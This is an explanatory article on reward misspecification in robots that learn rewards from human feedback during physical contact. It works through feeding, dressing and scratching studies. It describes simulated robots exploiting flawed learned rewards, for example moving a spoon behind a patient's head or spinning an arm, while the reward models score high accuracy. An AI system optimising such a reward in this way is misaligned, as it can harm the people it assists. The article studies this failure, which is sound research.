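# Reward misspecification in learned reward models for physical human-robot interaction

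## How robots learn rewards, and what changes when they touch people

Physical human-robot interaction covers robots that work close enough to people to touch them. Examples include robot arms that feed someone, pull a sleeve over an elbow or scratch an itch, and arms that share a workbench with a person. It is difficult to specify in advance how such a robot should behave, because good behaviour depends largely on the person beside it. Researchers therefore often have the robot infer a *reward function* from people. This is a rule that scores what the robot does, with higher scores counting as better. The robot then searches for the behaviour with the highest score.

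The *true reward* is the rule that expresses what the person wants. The robot has only an estimate of it, the *learned reward*. Many mismatches between the two are harmless. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch that can change which behaviour scores highest, in which case a robot that optimises the learned reward well may be very effective at doing the wrong thing.

### A cup of coffee, a laptop and a person

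A standard example in this literature is a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes an arm bringing a mug down from a cabinet to a table while someone sits nearby. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates an arm carrying a cup past a laptop and a person. The person cares about four things in that task. They want the cup upright, the robot's hand low over the table, and the hand well away horizontally from both the laptop and themselves.

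A *state* is a snapshot of the scene, such as the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it. An *action* is the next small movement. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states from start to finish, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The reward function gives each state a score, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its states' scores.

The simplest reward is a weighted sum:

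R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wk·fk

Each f is a *feature*, a measurable aspect of behaviour such as distance to the person. Each w is a *weight*, which fixes how much that feature counts and in which direction. In the coffee scene k is 4. Take two possible paths and some invented numbers, with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1 over the whole path:

| Feature | True weight | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|
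| Tilt of the cup | −4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Height above the table | −1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Distance to the laptop | +2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance to the person | +3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Reward** | | **2.0** | **1.0** |

Path A scores higher, so the robot takes it. If the last weight were zero, as if the robot had never learned to account for the person, path A's score would drop to 0.2 and path B's to 0.4. The robot would then take B because it scores higher, and would carry hot coffee close past someone's arm without any malfunction.

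A weighted sum works only if somebody supplies the right features beforehand. Mehta and Losey (2022) avoid this requirement in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* by using a neural network that maps each state to a score between −1 and 1. The network's internal parameters replace the weights w1 to wk. They tested it on two coffee-carrying tasks with 15 simulated people, each giving six pieces of teaching. They measured *regret*, which is how much less the robot's path earns than the best path under the true reward. The network did about as well as a weighted-sum method that had every relevant feature from the start.

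A network is still limited by its inputs. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a similar scene with a cup, a laptop and a person, and its network receives 19 numbers. Twelve give the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and seven give the positions of the person and the laptop and the height of the table. The inputs don't include distance to the person, so the network has to compute it from the coordinates. They also don't include contact force, which the network could not reliably reconstruct from those numbers. A robot's *hypothesis space* is the set of all reward functions it can represent, and replacing a sum with a network enlarges that space without making it complete.

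### Three ways to tell a robot what is wanted

In a *demonstration*, the person guides the arm by hand through the whole task. In a *pairwise preference*, the person watches two trajectories and picks the better one. A *physical correction* is a push, pull or twist that changes the robot's motion while it is moving.

Corrections are the form of feedback most specific to physical human-robot interaction. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm yields and then returns to its old plan once the person lets go. Losey and colleagues point out that people usually push for a reason. If someone presses the cup down towards the table, that is evidence that the robot's reward gives height the wrong weight. Their method smoothly bends the planned path around the pushed point, treats the bent path as what the person intended, and changes the reward weights accordingly.

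*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of human input as a choice from a set of options, and the robot infers which reward would make that choice sensible. For a preference, the set is clear because the robot has just shown the person both options. For a demonstration, the set is every trajectory the person could have given, and nobody writes that set down. A single demonstration can therefore carry much more information than a single comparison, but the robot may also assume the wrong set. For example, if a wheelchair user cannot guide the arm along the widest path around their own body, a robot that assumes they could will infer that they didn't want that path.

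The inputs also differ in how much effort they require from the person. Merker and colleagues compared ratings from two groups of 12 people, one guiding a real arm by hand and the other answering preference questions about simulated motions. Physical demand averaged 31.7 for guiding and 3.8 for answering. Overall workload was also lower for the questions, but with groups this small, that difference could be due to chance. Physical demand probably matters most for someone with limited arm strength.

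### From a choice to a reward

People are not perfectly consistent, so the robot needs a model of how their choices relate to what they want. The usual one is the *noisily rational* (or Boltzmann) model. It makes a better option exponentially more likely without making it certain. For a demonstration:

P(trajectory) = exp(β·R(trajectory)) / the sum of exp(β·R) over all possible trajectories

The *rationality coefficient*, β, sets how reliably the person's input is assumed to follow their true reward. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. As β approaches infinity, they always pick the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must score at least as high as every alternative. Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential form as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person who settles for something within a given margin of the best,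 where a wider margin means a lower β.

With only two options the formula shrinks to the *Bradley-Terry* model of a preference:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

If the two coffee paths have true rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, the person picks A 50% of the time at β = 0, about 73% at β = 1, and about 95% at β = 3.

The robot works backwards from the person's answers to infer the weights. Suppose it starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that distance to the person has weight 3 or that it has weight 0. The person picks A. That answer had a probability of 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.45 under the second, where B scores slightly higher. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence that distance to the person matters rises from 50% to 62%. Two more answers like it, treated as independent, raise it to 81%.

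The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Paths A and B have the same tilt and the same distance to the laptop, so the robot can't learn anything about the weights on tilt and distance from these answers, however many times it asks.

Long demonstrations are difficult to learn from because the sum over all possible trajectories can't be computed exactly, so methods approximate it. Mehta and Losey get around this by making slightly distorted copies of the person's trajectory and training the network to score the original above the copies, which in effect turns one demonstration into many preferences.

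A single β also assumes that the person takes equal care over every feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) doubt this in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Someone concentrating on keeping the cup level may let its distance to the laptop vary, and the standard model will treat that variation as evidence that the distance doesn't matter to them. The paper gives each feature its own β. This seems sensible, but the robot then has to infer which features the person was attending to.

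### What touch changes

The mathematics so far would also apply to a robot that never touches people, such as one that sorts parcels. Physical contact mostly changes what the features have to capture and how researchers can gather the data.

Some tasks require a robot to touch a person. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) call a task contact-rich when it cannot succeed without sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend closely on each other. Massaging a person meets this definition, while avoiding an obstacle does not. The coffee robot can treat the person as something to keep away from, but a robot that washes an arm has to touch the person before it can start, and from then on what matters is how hard it presses. Position is a poor guide to how hard the robot is pressing, because a command to move slightly further into a stiff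 surface can produce a large force.

A measure of task success can miss unsafe or misplaced contact, as a simulation of robot-assisted bathing shows. He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, built a simulated patient with soft tissue and joints that give way, and tuned it against real pushes on a medical manikin. No living person took part. One controller, in which a language model chose among scripted motions, completed 102 of 140 trials. In 79 of those, the robot also touched the correct body region and kept its force below a safety limit. The controller did not use a learned reward, but a reward that counted only completion would have scored the other 23 trials as full successes.

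Force is also hard to see. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a robot pull long sleeves onto 12 people over 264 trials while the people moved their arms. A small change in elbow angle can make the garment snag, and the camera often cannot detect it under a sleeve. The team trained a reward model on pairs of images, using the Bradley-Terry formula, to judge how far the dressing had progressed. They then added a separate penalty for excessive force, which the robot estimated from the torques in its own joints. The penalty was necessary because the image score measures progress, and two pictures of a half-dressed arm can look alike even if one of the arms hurts. On average, the robot covered 85% of the arm.

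People also differ in how they want a robot to help them. Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021), in *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, ran a study in which a robot offered people an empty spoon, fitted a shoe and put a jacket on them. Some people want the spoon placed in their mouth, and others want it held still so that they can lean forward. Most participants could tell when the robot was following their choices, and they were more satisfied when it did. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that the goal of a physical assistance task is often objective, while the preferred way of reaching it is personal. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) adds that preferences about a robot with a body extend to how much force it applies.

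Learning rewards is harder still when the features that matter are outcomes in the user's body, such as energy spent. Park and Collins (2026) consider assistive devices of this kind in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. The same controller setting produces different outcomes in different people, so the robot can learn a feature's value only by running the setting on that person and measuring the result. People also adapt to the device. Earlier work with exoskeletons, which Park and Collins use to set up their simulation, found that person and device took about 330 minutes to adapt to each other. A reward inferred in the first hour might therefore be correct about what the user wants while the robot's predictions of how to deliver it become outdated. Park and Collins's own tests used only simulated users, 30 in total.

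*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) observes that irreversible actions are disproportionately dangerous because no later learning can undo them. The risk of injuries such as burns rules out many standard machine learning methods. Mehta and Losey avoid trial-and-error learning because trying out trajectories beside a person may be unsafe. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a study in which people physically interacted with caregiving robots, left out the version without safety constraints whenever the task involved sharp tools. In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated artificial videos of robots harming people because recording real harm would be unethical.

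Designers have the most reason not to produce the examples that would best teach a robot what to avoid, which leaves a gap in the data. Merker and colleagues showed their preference questions in simulation because running arbitrary motions on a real arm is unsafe. A filter could block the dangerous motions, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite work finding that reward models calibrated on such data overrate behaviour that people reject.

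### Wrong rewards, weak optimisers and broken parts

A robot can hurt someone without any error in its reward. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, lists local faults, cyberattacks and unsafe decisions as sources of physical harm. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish alignment, which concerns whether a robot *should* do something, from the question of whether it *could*.

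Suppose the coffee arm takes path B, close to the person. Its learned reward may give the person no weight, so B scores higher than A. Better planning will not help, because a more capable optimiser will find B more reliably. Alternatively, the reward may be correct and score A higher, but the policy never found A. More computation or training would then help. The reward and the planner could also both be sound, while the camera misplaces the person by half a metre or a worn joint lets the arm drift.

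Regret cannot separate these cases because it measures only how bad the outcome was. If A is the best available path, the regret is 1.0 in all of them. To find the cause, an engineer has to score both paths with the learned reward, using the true positions of everything in the scene. If B still scores higher, the reward is at fault, and if A scores higher, the fault is in the optimiser, the sensors or the hardware.

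Watching a robot fail does not always show whether the cause was a reward error or a control fault. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the contents with its grip, which they classify as misalignment. This is a reward error if the reward contained nothing about grip force, but a control fault if the reward penalised force and the gripper overshot.

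## Ways a learned reward can get a feature wrong

The coffee robot's learned reward could give distance to the person a weight of zero for several reasons. The robot may have no feature for distance, or the person may have taught it too little about that feature. The robot may also have attributed the effect of distance to something else in the scene. A reward can also contain the feature in the wrong form, or depend on something that no sensor measures. These errors can produce similar behavior, but they need different fixes, and more teaching of the same kind fixes only some of them.

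### A missing feature

A feature is missing when the person cares about it but the robot's reward cannot represent it, usually because the designer did not anticipate it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes someone who pushes a cup down because they want the robot to carry it close to the table. The robot's reward has no term for height above the table, so the robot has to explain the push with the features it has. If the push also moved the cup slightly away from a laptop, the robot may conclude that the person wants more room around the laptop.

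Keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this, because a robot that uses Bayes' rule spreads its confidence over the rewards in its hypothesis space, and those confidences add up to 100% even if all of them are wrong. The robot can work out which reward fits best compared with the others, but not whether any of them fits well.

A richer hypothesis space can even hide the problem. Some wrong combination of features will often fit the latest push fairly well, and the robot will attribute the remaining mismatch to slight carelessness by the person. Bobu and colleagues expect that exposing the error would then take much more input, because each push might fit some hypothesis, and it would take many pushes to rule out every single hypothesis as an explanation for them all.

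The missing feature may be a property of an object. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, simulated a preference that the robot keep away from a laptop only while carrying an open cup. An earlier method, whose inputs included object positions but not whether the cup was open, learned the same rule for open and closed cups. A robot that follows such a rule must keep farther from the laptop than necessary with a closed cup or go too close to it with an open one.

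### An underspecified feature

Here the robot has the right feature, but the person's input does not determine its weight. Merker and colleagues give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen. The person keeps the knife well away from the hot stove and the overhead rack, but its distance from other people varies between demonstrations. The person may not have been able to watch everything at once, the arm may have been hard to guide, or nobody may have stood near the knife's route during the lesson.

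The resulting ambiguity is exact. With a separate rationality coefficient for each feature, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(β1·w1·f1 + β2·w2·f2 + ... + βk·wk·fk)

Each weight appears only multiplied by its own coefficient, so demonstrations can reveal at most the product of the two. If the product for distance to other people comes out as zero, the teacher could care a great deal about distance but not have attended to it (weight 3, coefficient 0), or could have attended to it carefully but not mind (weight 0, coefficient 3). Both explanations give every possible demonstration the same probability. A large spread in the distances can flag the feature as suspect, but it can't show which explanation is right. Under the standard model, a zero product means indifference. When the feature is the distance between a knife and a person, mistaking inattention for indifference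 is more dangerous than the reverse.

A single coefficient β for the whole reward creates a similar but harmless ambiguity, because doubling β and halving every weight changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking of paths. With one coefficient per feature, the ambiguity affects the relative weights, and a change in one weight can switch the best path, as in the coffee example.

An underspecified feature does not always lead to bad behaviour. In simulations of the coffee task, Merker and colleagues found that demonstrators who ignored height above the table could still produce paths that did well on height, as a side effect of attending to the other three features.

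### A distractor feature

A distractor is a feature that does not matter to the person but occurs alongside one that does. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward that favors red predicts every answer correctly. With that reward, the robot picks the wrong box when the small one is red.

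A test of this used simulated cubes and no human participants. A reward model that worked from camera images chose the right trajectory in 83% of new comparisons with the original colours, but in only 17% with the colours swapped. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model must have relied heavily on colour.

Physical corrections are prone to this problem because a single push changes many things at once. As Ngui and colleagues point out, dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They placed an irrelevant cup next to the laptop and, instead of running a user study, recorded their own examples of a virtual robot moving away. All the models they trained on the robot's motions learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, and none linked the preference to the laptop.

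The same could happen with a person. If someone always sits at the left end of the table during teaching, the robot may learn to avoid the left end, and then pass close to them when they change seats.

### A feature in the wrong form

A robot can measure the right feature and still score it wrongly. Let d be the signed distance in metres from the mouth to the spoon, positive when the spoon is in front of the mouth and negative when it has gone past. If the person wants the spoon at their mouth, the true reward is −|d|. If the robot learns −d instead, its reward keeps increasing as the spoon moves past the mouth.

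| Position of the spoon | d | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 10 cm in front | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 cm past the mouth | −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The two rewards are identical wherever d is zero or more. At d = −0.15, the learned reward is +0.15, which is higher than the reward for a spoon at the mouth. The spoon can only reach that position by going around or into the person's head.

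*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated feeding task in which the learned reward rose as the spoon moved behind the patient's head, where few if any of the training trajectories went. Removing distractors from the inputs did not fix the problem, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant to the task.

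A learned reward could get force wrong in a similar way. Someone with an itch wants pressure, but only up to a point. If all the training examples involve gentle contact, a reward that always increases with pressure may fit them perfectly.

### A feature the sensors cannot observe

Sometimes a preference depends on information the reward model doesn't receive. In another version of the simulated feeding task, Tien and colleagues withheld information about the food from the model. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded in 4% of trials, compared with 97% when the model had full information.

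A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of trials even though it had no information about the food either. The robot could therefore feed well without observing the food, but the reward model needed that information to learn what counted as good feeding. This suggests that an extra sensor could be worth fitting during training even if the finished robot doesn't have it.

The preferences still depended on the food, and the reward model fit them partly by putting more weight on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which affected the true reward. An unobserved feature can therefore lead a model to rely on irrelevant inputs.

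A quantity the robot doesn't measure is also, in one sense, a missing feature, but the repair is different. A designer can add height above the table to a reward by writing another term, because the robot already measures its hand's position. Accounting for food on a spoon or pressure under a sleeve requires a new sensor, or a way to estimate the quantity from existing sensors.

### Wrong assumptions about the person

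A learned reward can be wrong even when all its features are right, because the robot also relies on a model of how people choose. Part of that model is the *choice set*, the options the person could have picked. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and higher prices.

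The same error can affect the wheelchair user who cannot guide a robot arm far from their body. Suppose they can move it past themselves only at 10 cm or 20 cm, and they choose 20 cm. The robot initially considers two rewards equally likely, one that adds a point for every 10 cm of distance and one that subtracts a point. It uses the noisily rational model with β = 1.

| Distances the robot assumes were possible | The robot's odds after one demonstration |
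|---|---|
| 10 and 20 cm (correct) | 2.7 to 1 that the person wants the arm further away |
| 10, 20, 40 and 60 cm | 16 to 1 that they want it closer |
| 20, 40 and 60 cm | 55 to 1 that they want it closer |

The last case is the worst because the person wants distance, but their choice is the closest of all the options the robot considers. The robot therefore infers that they prefer closeness.

Freedman and colleagues studied such errors with simulated people in small grid worlds, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. They measured regret against a robot that knew the true choice set. When the best option was available to the person, wrong assumptions about the other options caused almost no regret on average (within 0.04 of zero). When the best option existed only in the robot's assumed set, mean regret was 0.23 if that set also included everything the person could do. If the set left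 out some of the person's real options, mean regret was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. The median was zero for every type of error, so the high averages came from a minority of cases with large regret.

They also proved that expected regret is zero if the person gives the same feedback whichever of the two sets they have and the robot is as likely to confuse the sets in one direction as in the other, because each loss is then cancelled by an equal gain. Real design errors may not be so balanced. For example, a designer who forgets that some users have limited reach will make the same mistake for all of them.

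Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set. In the wheelchair example, that reduces the odds favouring the wrong conclusion from 55:1 to 16:1, but the robot still draws it. To draw the right one, the robot needs to know how far the person can reach. If the person does something outside the assumed set, the error is easy to detect, and the robot can fall back on a safe default.

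People depart from the noisily rational model in other ways, such as misjudging how a robot arm responds to its controls. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared several such departures in simulation and found that wrongly assuming a person was noisily rational did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may take a nearby reward because they overlooked a better one further away, and a robot that assumes noisy rationality will infer that the nearby one was about as good.

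How accurate does the model of the person have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. They prove that a person's behaviour can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. However, the proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe. Under a smoothness condition that rules out such cases, they show that

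expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c)·D

D measures how far the person's real behaviour is from the assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations they meet, so a better model of people gives a tighter guarantee. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the weights. The result assumes that the data would identify a single reward if the model were correct. If the person did not attend to a feature, their behaviour does not depend on its weight, so no positive c exists and there is no guarantee.

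### When more data helps

More data helps most when the errors are random. If someone attends to the knife's distance from people but guides the arm a little unsteadily, those errors should average out over many demonstrations.

Several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data, because they would all produce the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and call the reward *partially identifiable* in that case. The ambiguity is harmless if all of those rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. Doubling a reward, for example, does not change which policy is best. The scale could matter if a designer later adds a separate penalty for force, because doubling the learned reward would halve the penalty's relative importance.

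In the spoon example, comparisons between positions in front of the mouth can't distinguish the rewards −|d| and −d, however many there are, because both rewards predict the same answers there. A single comparison between a spoon at the mouth and one 15 cm past it would help distinguish them. With β = 10, the person picks the spoon at the mouth 82% of the time under the true reward and 18% under the wrong one. If the person picks the spoon at the mouth, the robot's confidence in the true reward rises from 50% to 82%.

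A larger dataset may include more of these rare cases, which could partly explain why feeding success in Tien and colleagues' simulations rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326. Success in a scratching task, however, stayed close to zero. When the simulated judge made random errors, adding comparisons seemed to make the resulting behaviour worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed just below 3%.

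Extra examples can reinforce a false link between a distractor and the reward. When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, a standard model's accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours rose only from 57% to 69%. When each comparison came with a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", their best method improved from 73% to 91%. Ngui and colleagues instead replayed the same robot motion while moving the laptop away from the cup, so only the laptop's position could explain the change. One of their models then learned nearly the right area to avoid, while two others learned an area that was too wide.

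Repeating demonstrations did not fix underspecified features in a study by Merker and colleagues, in which 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. Although the researchers told participants about all four objectives, three more demonstrations per task without further guidance worsened the learned reward by an average of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the robot has the wrong choice set, more data can make it more confident in the wrong answer. One demonstration like the wheelchair user's gives odds of 55 to 1 that the person wants the arm closer, and three, treated as independent, would give odds of more than 160,000 to 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of learning rewards from behaviour, concludes that completely eliminating ambiguity and errors in the human model will never be realistic, except perhaps in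 very narrow domains.

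## What optimisation does with a wrong feature: simulated feeding and scratching

A wrong feature in a learned reward does no harm until a robot optimises that reward. Tien and colleagues, whose simulated robot moved its spoon behind a patient's head, describe their work as the first systematic study of this problem for learned rewards. Earlier evidence consisted mostly of anecdotes from video games, simple navigation tasks and language models. The patients in the study were simulated, and the answers to the preference questions came from a formula rather than from people.

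### How the experiment worked

Two of the tasks come from Assistive Gym, a physics simulator for assistive robots. In one, a robot arm has to bring food to a person's mouth on a spoon. In the other, it has to scratch an itch on a person's arm. In a third task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, with no person present.

The simulator's designers wrote a true reward for each task. For feeding, it combines the distance from spoon to mouth, the size of the robot's actions, how much food ends up in the mouth or on the floor, and a comfort score that covers factors such as force on the person and food that hits them. The researchers first trained an expert policy on this reward, then replaced a share of its actions with random ones, at six levels from 0% to 100%. This produced 324 trajectories, ranging from competent feeding to random movement. Pairing every trajectory with every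 other gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons, each labelled by which trajectory had the higher true reward.

A small neural network learned a reward from those answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The robot then learned a policy by *reinforcement learning*. It took a million steps in the simulator, and the algorithm gradually made actions that led to high learned rewards more likely. The researchers scored the policy with the true reward only after this training.

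These were generous conditions. The judge never made a mistake, and the network's inputs included every quantity that the true reward depends on.

### Accurate rewards, bad policies

The researchers tested each learned reward on 1,770 comparisons between 60 new trajectories. They also trained a second policy directly on the true reward, to show what the robot could achieve. Policy results are averages over three training runs.

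| | Reacher | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| **Success rate** | | | |
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| **Score under the learned reward** | | | |
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
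| **Score under the true reward** | | | |
| Policy trained on the learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |

The learned reward was at fault, because it scored the bad policy more than twice as high as the good one. If reinforcement learning had only failed to find good feeding, good feeding would still have scored higher. In a fifth simulated task, a running robot trained on the largest dataset also did badly, but there the fault lay in the reinforcement learning, since the learned reward scored the good policy at 816 and the bad one at 191. The true reward in that task depends on little more than forward speed, which the network received as an input.

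The 60% success rate probably makes the feeding policy look better than it is. If its successful trials had earned as much true reward as the good policy's average, its failures would have averaged about −265. Either the failures were very bad or many of the successes were rough on the patient. Both possibilities matter as much as how often the robot delivers the food, because it moves a spoon near someone's face.

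The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the head and even behind it because its reward used the signed distance to the mouth. Nearly all the poor states in the training data were in front of the mouth, so the network learned to reward movement in one direction. The scratching reward had the same fault along another axis. It also gave weight to the commands sent to two of the arm's joints, although those commands are irrelevant to scratching. The robot kept the tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles. In the Reacher task, the arm folded up and spun.

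These bad rewards could score over 90% accuracy on the test because most of the comparisons were easy. If the 60 test trajectories were spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, about 85% of the pairs compared behaviour at different levels. Ranking those pairs mainly requires distinguishing competent from clumsy behaviour, which the learned rewards did well. The feeding reward correctly ranked spilling food below feeding. The Reacher reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but gave a very high score to an arm that was folded and spinning fast. The training data contained a slight link between speed and reward, and few if any examples of an arm spinning that fast.

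### How a small error leads to unfamiliar behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches through a huge number of behaviours for those with the highest learned reward. A behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its value. Training examples keep the errors small for familiar behaviour, so the largest overestimates tend to be for unfamiliar behaviour, and a policy that keeps improving its score tends to move towards those overestimates.

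Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in general. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, summarise their result as showing that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation. A simple case shows why. Suppose the robot chooses one behaviour from a finite list. Let D(x) be the share of the training data that behaviour x makes up, and let e be the average size of the reward's error over that data. The robot picks the behaviour with the highest learned reward, so

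regret = true reward of the best behaviour − true reward of the chosen one

regret ≤ (underestimate of the best behaviour) + (overestimate of the chosen one)

The second line follows because the learned reward scores the chosen behaviour at least as high as the best one, so errors in the two scores must account for the whole loss. A behaviour that makes up a share D(x) of the data contributes D(x) times its error to the average, so its own error can't exceed e/D(x). Therefore

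regret ≤ e/D(best) + e/D(chosen)

The last term is the problem because optimisation determines which behaviour is chosen. If that behaviour is rare in the training data, D(chosen) is tiny and the bound is too loose to be useful.

The signed-distance reward overrates a spoon position 15 cm past the mouth by 0.30. If one training example in a thousand shows the spoon there and the reward is exact everywhere else, the average error is 0.0003, but the robot still chooses that position, with a regret of 0.15. If only one example in a million shows it, the average error falls to 0.0000003 and the regret is still 0.15. The problem would also be missed in a test set drawn from the same source, because the bad position would be just as rare there.

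The inequality also guarantees a regret below 0.1 if every behaviour makes up at least 0.1% of the data and the average error is below 0.00005. But a robot arm has too many possible motions for any dataset to contain a useful share of each.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help either. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, with answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The learned weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, when errors are weighted by how well the data covers them. But in a constructed example with four options, a policy that maximises the learned reward falls short of the best option by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. In the same example, a policy that penalises poorly covered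 options gets steadily closer to the best one. The result proves only that such failures are possible. The evidence that they happen in assistive tasks comes from experiments like the feeding one.

Tien and colleagues also estimated how far their policies had moved from the training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in that data from those the finished policy visited, then used its output to estimate the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The estimate was 45.7 for the feeding reward that received no information about the food and 4.7 for the one that did. However, the estimate was not a reliable warning sign, since removing irrelevant inputs from the feeding reward raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 without making the robot feed any better.

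### What made the problem better or worse

**Distractor features.** In Reacher, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors removed. In feeding, about half of the reward's inputs were distractors, such as the robot's joint angles and the head's position in the room. Removing them all didn't help, because the signed-distance error involves an input that the reward needs, the difference between the spoon and mouth positions. Deleting that input would have removed the error, but also most of the information about where the mouth was. A better fix would be an input that gives the distance without its sign.

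The researchers replaced the perfect judge with four imperfect ones. One followed the noisily rational model with β = 1, one gave slightly less weight to the earlier parts of a trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The resulting behaviour was much worse, but test accuracy stayed high. With the noisily rational judge and the one that skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with the perfect judge. Some rewards that were 99.5% accurate on held-out data produced worse behaviour than rewards that were trained on fewer comparisons and were 98.5% accurate.

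If people skip pairs of poor trajectories, the reward model gets no data on which of the two is worse. This matters even though nobody wants either behaviour, because the robot may try both while it is learning. A patient who finds such questions pointless or unpleasant might well skip them.

Performance improved steadily with network size only in the feeding task with the largest dataset, even though larger networks can represent more complicated rewards. In Reacher, performance rose and then fell below that of the smallest network, and on small datasets larger networks tended to do worse. A possible reason is that, in one comparison, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it in the states the policy visited.

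Hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97% to 4% and the average true reward from 126 to −121. The 97% comes from a separate comparison, and Tien and colleagues do not explain why it is so much higher than the 60% in their main results. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but 4% is far below either figure.

Bringing the spoon close to the mouth is a means of feeding someone, but the learned reward treated it as the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example where even a slight confusion of this kind leads to very poor results once an agent optimises the reward. In the feeding task the confusion was almost unavoidable, because the network could measure how close the spoon was to the mouth but not whether the person was being fed.

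**A combined feature for scratching.** Scratching resisted every fix so far. The researchers gave the reward more data, a larger network, no distractors, perfect answers and full information, and the robot still could not scratch. The difficulty seems to lie in how the true reward combines its inputs. A movement counts as a scratch only if

- the tool touches the person close to the itch,
- the point of contact has moved by more than a set distance since the last contact, and
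- the force is no higher than a set limit.

Moving the tool earns a reward only while the tool touches the right place, and pressing harder is acceptable only up to a force limit. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learned simpler patterns rather than these conditions. Such patterns held throughout a trajectory, like the link between reward and certain joint commands.

They then added one input, "scratched", which told the network whether the robot had just made a valid scratch. Performance improved greatly, and the estimated divergence fell from 15.6 to 8.6. This shows that the right high-level feature can greatly improve a poor learned reward, but the simulator computed that feature from a definition of scratching its designers already had. Outside simulation, a designer would need to know in advance what the person counts as a good scratch and have sensors good enough to detect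 one. The simulator's definition would not cover someone who wants slow, firm pressure in one place.

### Attempts to keep the robot near familiar behaviour

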